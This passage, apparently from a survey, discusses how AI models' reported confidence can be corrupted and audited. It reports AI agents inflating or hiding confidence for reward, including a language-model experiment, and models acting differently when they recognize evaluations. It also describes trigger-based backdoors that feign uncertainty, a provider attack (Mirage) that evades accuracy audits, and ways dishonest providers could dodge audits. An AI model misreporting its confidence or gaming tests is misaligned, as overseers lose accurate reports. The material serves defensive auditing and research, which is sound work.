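An attacker who can alter the model doesn't have to search for inputs that distort its confidence. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. With the trigger present, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the answers to a multiple-choice question, while its original answer stays slightly ahead. For example, a question with six options might change like this:

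| | Answer B | Each of the other five | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.70 bits |
| With the trigger | 0.20 | 0.16 | 2.58 bits |

Zeng and colleagues installed the backdoor by fine-tuning on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They tried three kinds of trigger: a short inserted text, a slight change in phrasing, and a prompt rewritten in the style of Shakespeare. With the inserted text, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for Qwen2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and on 97.2% for Yi 34B, although the abstract gives 100% for all four. An attack counted as a success if the uncertainty rose at all, so these rates don't show how large the increase was.

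The backdoor also worked in situations the fine-tuning hadn't covered. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the success rate stayed at 100% for three models and fell to 76.8% for Mistral. On medical questions, it was 57.2% for Mistral and much higher for the others.

Zeng and colleagues tried three defenses on Mistral. Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%. Deleting words that make the text less predictable, a common way to remove triggers, lowered it only to 98%. Removing the 20% of the model's weights closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%.

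This backdoor would direct a search to questions that the model answers correctly, wasting the tester's time. The opposite backdoor, which makes wrong answers look certain, would do more damage because the search would reach the failures last. Zeng and colleagues didn't test that version. They also limited the attack to multiple-choice questions, partly because there is no settled way to measure uncertainty in free text. With either backdoor, the model would appear to behave normally to a tester whose inputs don't contain the trigger.

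### Providers that create doubt on purpose

Later work considered that the model's owner may be the attacker. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender makes its model unsure about them and then uses that uncertainty to justify sending them through a long manual review.

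Their attack, Mirage, trains a classifier normally on most inputs. In the region that the owner has chosen, it trains the classifier towards these probabilities for C possible labels:

$$t(\ell)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{for the correct label}\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{for every other label}\end{cases}$$

With three labels and ε = 0.1, the correct label gets a probability of 0.4 and the others get 0.3 each. The classifier still predicts the correct label, so an accuracy audit would not reveal a problem, but its reported confidence is very low.

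Rabanser and colleagues also proved that an owner can alter a network so that its raw scores change by chosen amounts inside a region and stay exactly the same everywhere else. Proof that the reported confidence came from the network therefore doesn't rule out false doubt, because the owner can build that doubt into the network itself.

Their defense relies on Mirage making the classifier underconfident. An auditor supplies a reference dataset with known labels, and the owner runs the model on it. The owner then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the calibration error is below a set limit without revealing the model's weights.

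The audit works better if it checks each confidence level separately. Suppose the targeted region contains 1% of the data, and the model is right 95% of the time there but reports 40% confidence. This adds only 0.0055 to the overall calibration error, which could easily go unnoticed. But if few other inputs have a confidence near 40%, the bin for that level will show a gap of nearly 55 percentage points between accuracy and confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which presents the same defense, shows such an outlier in a calibration plot, at the confidence level the attack targeted.

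The defense depends on a reference dataset that covers the targeted region. An auditor with no examples of the affected applicants would measure good calibration and learn nothing about how the model treats them.

### A reward for sounding confident

Nobody has to tamper with a model for its reports to be wrong if training or use rewards it for sounding confident. Suppose an agent will succeed at a task with probability p and reports a probability r. Afterwards it loses points equal to the squared error, which is (1 − r)² if it succeeds and r² if it fails. Its expected loss is

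$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

This is smallest at r = p, so the agent does best by telling the truth. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Now suppose the agent also gains g times its report, perhaps because users prefer confident answers. Its expected payoff is

$$-(r-p)^2-p(1-p)+gr$$

The derivative with respect to r is −2(r − p) + g, which is zero at

$$r=p+\frac g2$$

Reports can't exceed 1, so an agent reports 1 whenever p + g/2 is above 1. With g = 0.2, it reports a true probability of 0.45 as 0.55 and any true probability above 0.9 as 1.

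This shift hardly affects a search that ranks tasks by reported confidence, because the order stays the same except for ties at the top. But a tester who examines every task with a report below 0.5 now misses those with a true probability between 0.4 and 0.5. A tester who knows g can correct for this by subtracting g/2 from each report. If the agent's score is instead the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the shift is roughly g × p(1 − p). This is largest for probabilities near 0.5, so subtracting the same amount from every report no longer works.

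A distortion confined to certain tasks is much worse for a search than one that shifts every report equally. Suppose that a tester can check 50 of 1,000 tasks and picks those with the lowest reported probability of success. The agent's true probability of success is 0.3 on 50 of the tasks and 0.9 on the rest. If it adds 0.1 to every report, the tester still checks the right 50. If it instead reports 0.99 for ten of the hard tasks and the truth for everything else, the tester misses those ten, and nothing in the other reports reveals the omission. The calibration error is 0.1 in the first case and only about 0.007 in the second, so a tester who relied on it would prefer the second set of reports, which hides ten of the tasks the agent is most likely to fail.

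### Approval thresholds

The reward often depends on a decision, such as whether the agent may act without human review. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an overseer who wants to approve an agent only if its true probability of success is at least p_min. The agent reports this probability, loses β times the squared error of its report, and gains γ if the overseer approves. The overseer chooses how the chance of approval depends on the report.

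The overseer provably can't have both truthful reports and the best possible decisions. If the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, every report shifts by the same amount, as in the example with g. But such a rule can't separate agents just above p_min from those just below it. Any rule that does separate them rewards some agents for misreporting, so the overseer's best rule causes the miscalibration.

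The way out is to accept inflated reports and set the bar higher. An agent exactly at p_min will exaggerate only until the penalty equals the value of approval. With squared error, this happens at a report of

$$r_0=p_{\min}+\sqrt{\gamma/\beta}$$

Lovén and Tarkoma call r₀ the reserve. In their running example, p_min is 0.4 and γ/β is 0.09, so the reserve is 0.7. If the overseer approves every report of at least 0.7, an agent with a true probability of 0.5 gains by reporting 0.7, because the penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 is less than the 0.09 that approval is worth. An agent with a true probability of 0.35 would face a penalty of 0.35² = 0.1225 for reporting 0.7, so it reports honestly and the overseer turns it down. The overseer approves exactly the agents it should, although many of the reports are false.

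This makes the threshold work for the overseer, but a tester loses the ranking. Every agent with a true probability between 0.4 and 0.7 reports exactly 0.7, and no correction can recover the differences between them, so a tester cannot tell which of the approved agents are weakest. A uniform shift, by contrast, preserves the ranking but makes the threshold unreliable.

The overseer also has to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If γ/β is really 0.16, agents with a true probability as low as 0.3 will pass a bar of 0.7. If it is 0.04, the overseer will reject good agents whose true probability is between 0.4 and 0.5. If approval is worth more than the largest possible penalty, which is 0.36 in this example, no suitable bar exists. The model covers a single decision and assumes that the agent knows its true probability of success, which current AI models often don't.

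### The Confidence Game

An agent with customers also has a reputation to protect. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyzes a user who can either do a task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI agent to try it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed or fail, and it reports high or low confidence. If she delegates the task, the agent collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. The user doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, and she sees its performance only when she delegates.

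Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in the two-round version of this game, because an agent could always gain by departing from it. If the user expected honest reports, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report, so an agent facing a hard task could report high confidence, take the fee and keep its reputation. If the agent would instead lose the next fee after a single failure, inflating every report benefits it only if the value of the present fee divided by the value of the next exceeds the probability of failing.

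An agent can also have reasons to under-report. A low report usually means that the user does the task herself and learns nothing about the agent's ability, so an agent can use low reports to avoid being found out. For an agent to hide confidence that it really has, the user must regard a low report at least as favorably as a high one. This is possible if she thinks most agents are dishonest and often call hard tasks easy, because high confidence is then a bad sign. If a share h of agents is honest, the dishonest ones must report high confidence more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, by at least

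$$\frac{h}{1-h}$$

With 20% honest agents, the difference must be at least 25 percentage points. It can't exceed 100 points, so honest agents can't be the majority. In this equilibrium the dishonest agents report low confidence on easy tasks, so a search that started with their low-confidence tasks would start with the easy ones.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true probability of success on each task, so any false report had to come from the incentives rather than ignorance. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model reported high confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones. It inflated its confidence less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium is to inflate every time, the model did so on 71.6% of hard tasks, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

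These reports would still be somewhat useful in a search. If half the tasks are hard, about 96% of the low reports come from hard tasks, so a tester who follows them rarely wastes a check. But the low reports cover only 44% of the hard tasks, and the AUROC is about 0.71, compared with 1 for honest reports.

In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions without being told its chances. When asked directly, it was overconfident, with an average confidence of 82.2% and an accuracy of 72.6%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. More importantly for a search, its reported confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers fell from 28.5 to 13.9 points.

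Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted reports like those in the first experiment would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent misreports, because the reports no longer contain the information. The experiments show how one model behaves when a prompt gives it something to gain, but they don't show that commercial models inflate their confidence in ordinary use for the same reason.

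### Which signals a model or provider can misreport

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to distort because it is ordinary text. A model can write "95%" whatever its chance of being right, without changing anything else it does. Self-predictions can be distorted in the same way. Shi and colleagues list several possible forms of strategic misreporting, including hiding doubt to seem reliable, matching the confidence the listener expects, and claiming less ability than the model has.

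Token probabilities are harder to falsify, because a model that samples from them can't change them without changing its behavior. Greedy decoding makes falsifying them easier, because only the ranking of the tokens then affects the reply. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor leaves the answers unchanged only under greedy decoding. In the invented example, greedy decoding picks answer B with or without the trigger, while sampling picks B 90% of the time without the trigger and 20% of the time with it.

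A company that runs a model for others can also return false probabilities or answer with a different model. An outside tester who reads probabilities from the company's interface is therefore trusting the company as well as the model.

Even accurate probabilities apply only to the prompt that produced them. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.001 when a request looks like a test and 0.2 when the same request looks like real use. A tester with white-box access would measure 0.001 on the test prompt, and sampling from that prompt would confirm it. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that leading models change their behavior when they recognize an evaluation, and that reasoning models recognize evaluations more often. A search guided by probabilities would then target the model's weak spots in tests, which may differ from those in real use.

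### Checking reported uncertainty

The most direct check on a reported probability is to sample. If an interface gives the first token of a reply a probability of 0.30 but only 200 of 1,000 replies start with it, the number is false or the service uses a different decoding setting. To check a forecast about behavior, the tester compares it with how often the behavior occurs. The number of outcomes needed to detect a distortion grows with the inverse square of its size. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, detecting an exaggeration of one percentage point takes on the order of a hundred times as many outcomes as detecting one of ten points.

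Sampling is less reliable as a check on whether answers are correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, explain how reinforcement learning can cause this. In an idealized account, training turns the original probability of a line of reasoning t into

$$\pi_\beta(t\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{original}}(t\mid x)\,e^{R(x,t)/\beta}$$

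Here R is the reward, and a smaller β lets training move the model further from the original. Suppose the original model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the first earns one more point of reward than the second. With β = 0.5, the trained model gives the first answer 92% of the time. Its samples agree much more often, whether or not it has become more accurate.

Biéchy and colleagues tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on three sets of questions. They found that asking a model to state its confidence or rephrasing the question was little or no better than repeating the same question. The better of these methods reduced calibration error by 3.1% on average compared with repetition. Changes borrowed from jailbreaks, such as adding random characters to a harmless question, reduced it by up to 15.8%, apparently because they bring back some of the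 variation that training removed. Repetition is therefore the baseline that more elaborate measures of confidence should beat.

Testers can also check a quick answer against a slower one, much as longer searches revealed some of KataGo's losing moves. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, which uses the same base model but can reason first, on 96 pages with false claims. When instructed to be cautious, Luna Decisions was right on 38.5% of the pages. GPT-6 Luna with reasoning was right on 95.8%, using fewer than 30 reasoning tokens on average and taking 1.9 seconds instead of 0.3. Reasoning doesn't account for the whole difference, because GPT-6 Luna was right on 68.8% of the pages even with reasoning switched off. But a tester who looked for disagreements between Luna Decisions and the reasoning version would find most of Luna Decisions' confident errors on these pages.

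Checks on providers look for changes in the model behind the interface. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly request a single token and compare its average log-probability over time. This method detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but it can't show that the provider was serving the right model to begin with.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider is running the model it claims to run, using only the returned text and a local copy of that model. It counts replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. On 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 test settings, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that answered a tenth of requests with another model. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), a dishonest provider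 could recognize unusual audit questions and send only those to the genuine model, so audits have to look like ordinary use.

A tester can look for strategic misreporting by changing what the model stands to gain and comparing its reports. Arghal and colleagues did this by asking for confidence on mathematics questions inside and outside the game. Shi and colleagues recommend such comparisons. They also recommend checking whether a model's actions match its stated intentions and looking for signs of deception in its reasoning or internal activations. To check whether a model behaves differently in tests, a tester can compare its behavior on prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use. If the model can tell that both are tests, the comparison may show no difference.

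A tester can also reserve some checks for inputs chosen at random from those the model is confident about. If 2% of them are failures, 150 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, however misleading the reported confidence is. Much rarer failures require far more checks, as they do with plain sampling. The sample also has to include the conditions that cause the distortion. Random checks on clean pages, no matter how many, would have shown that Jev was accurate and well calibrated.
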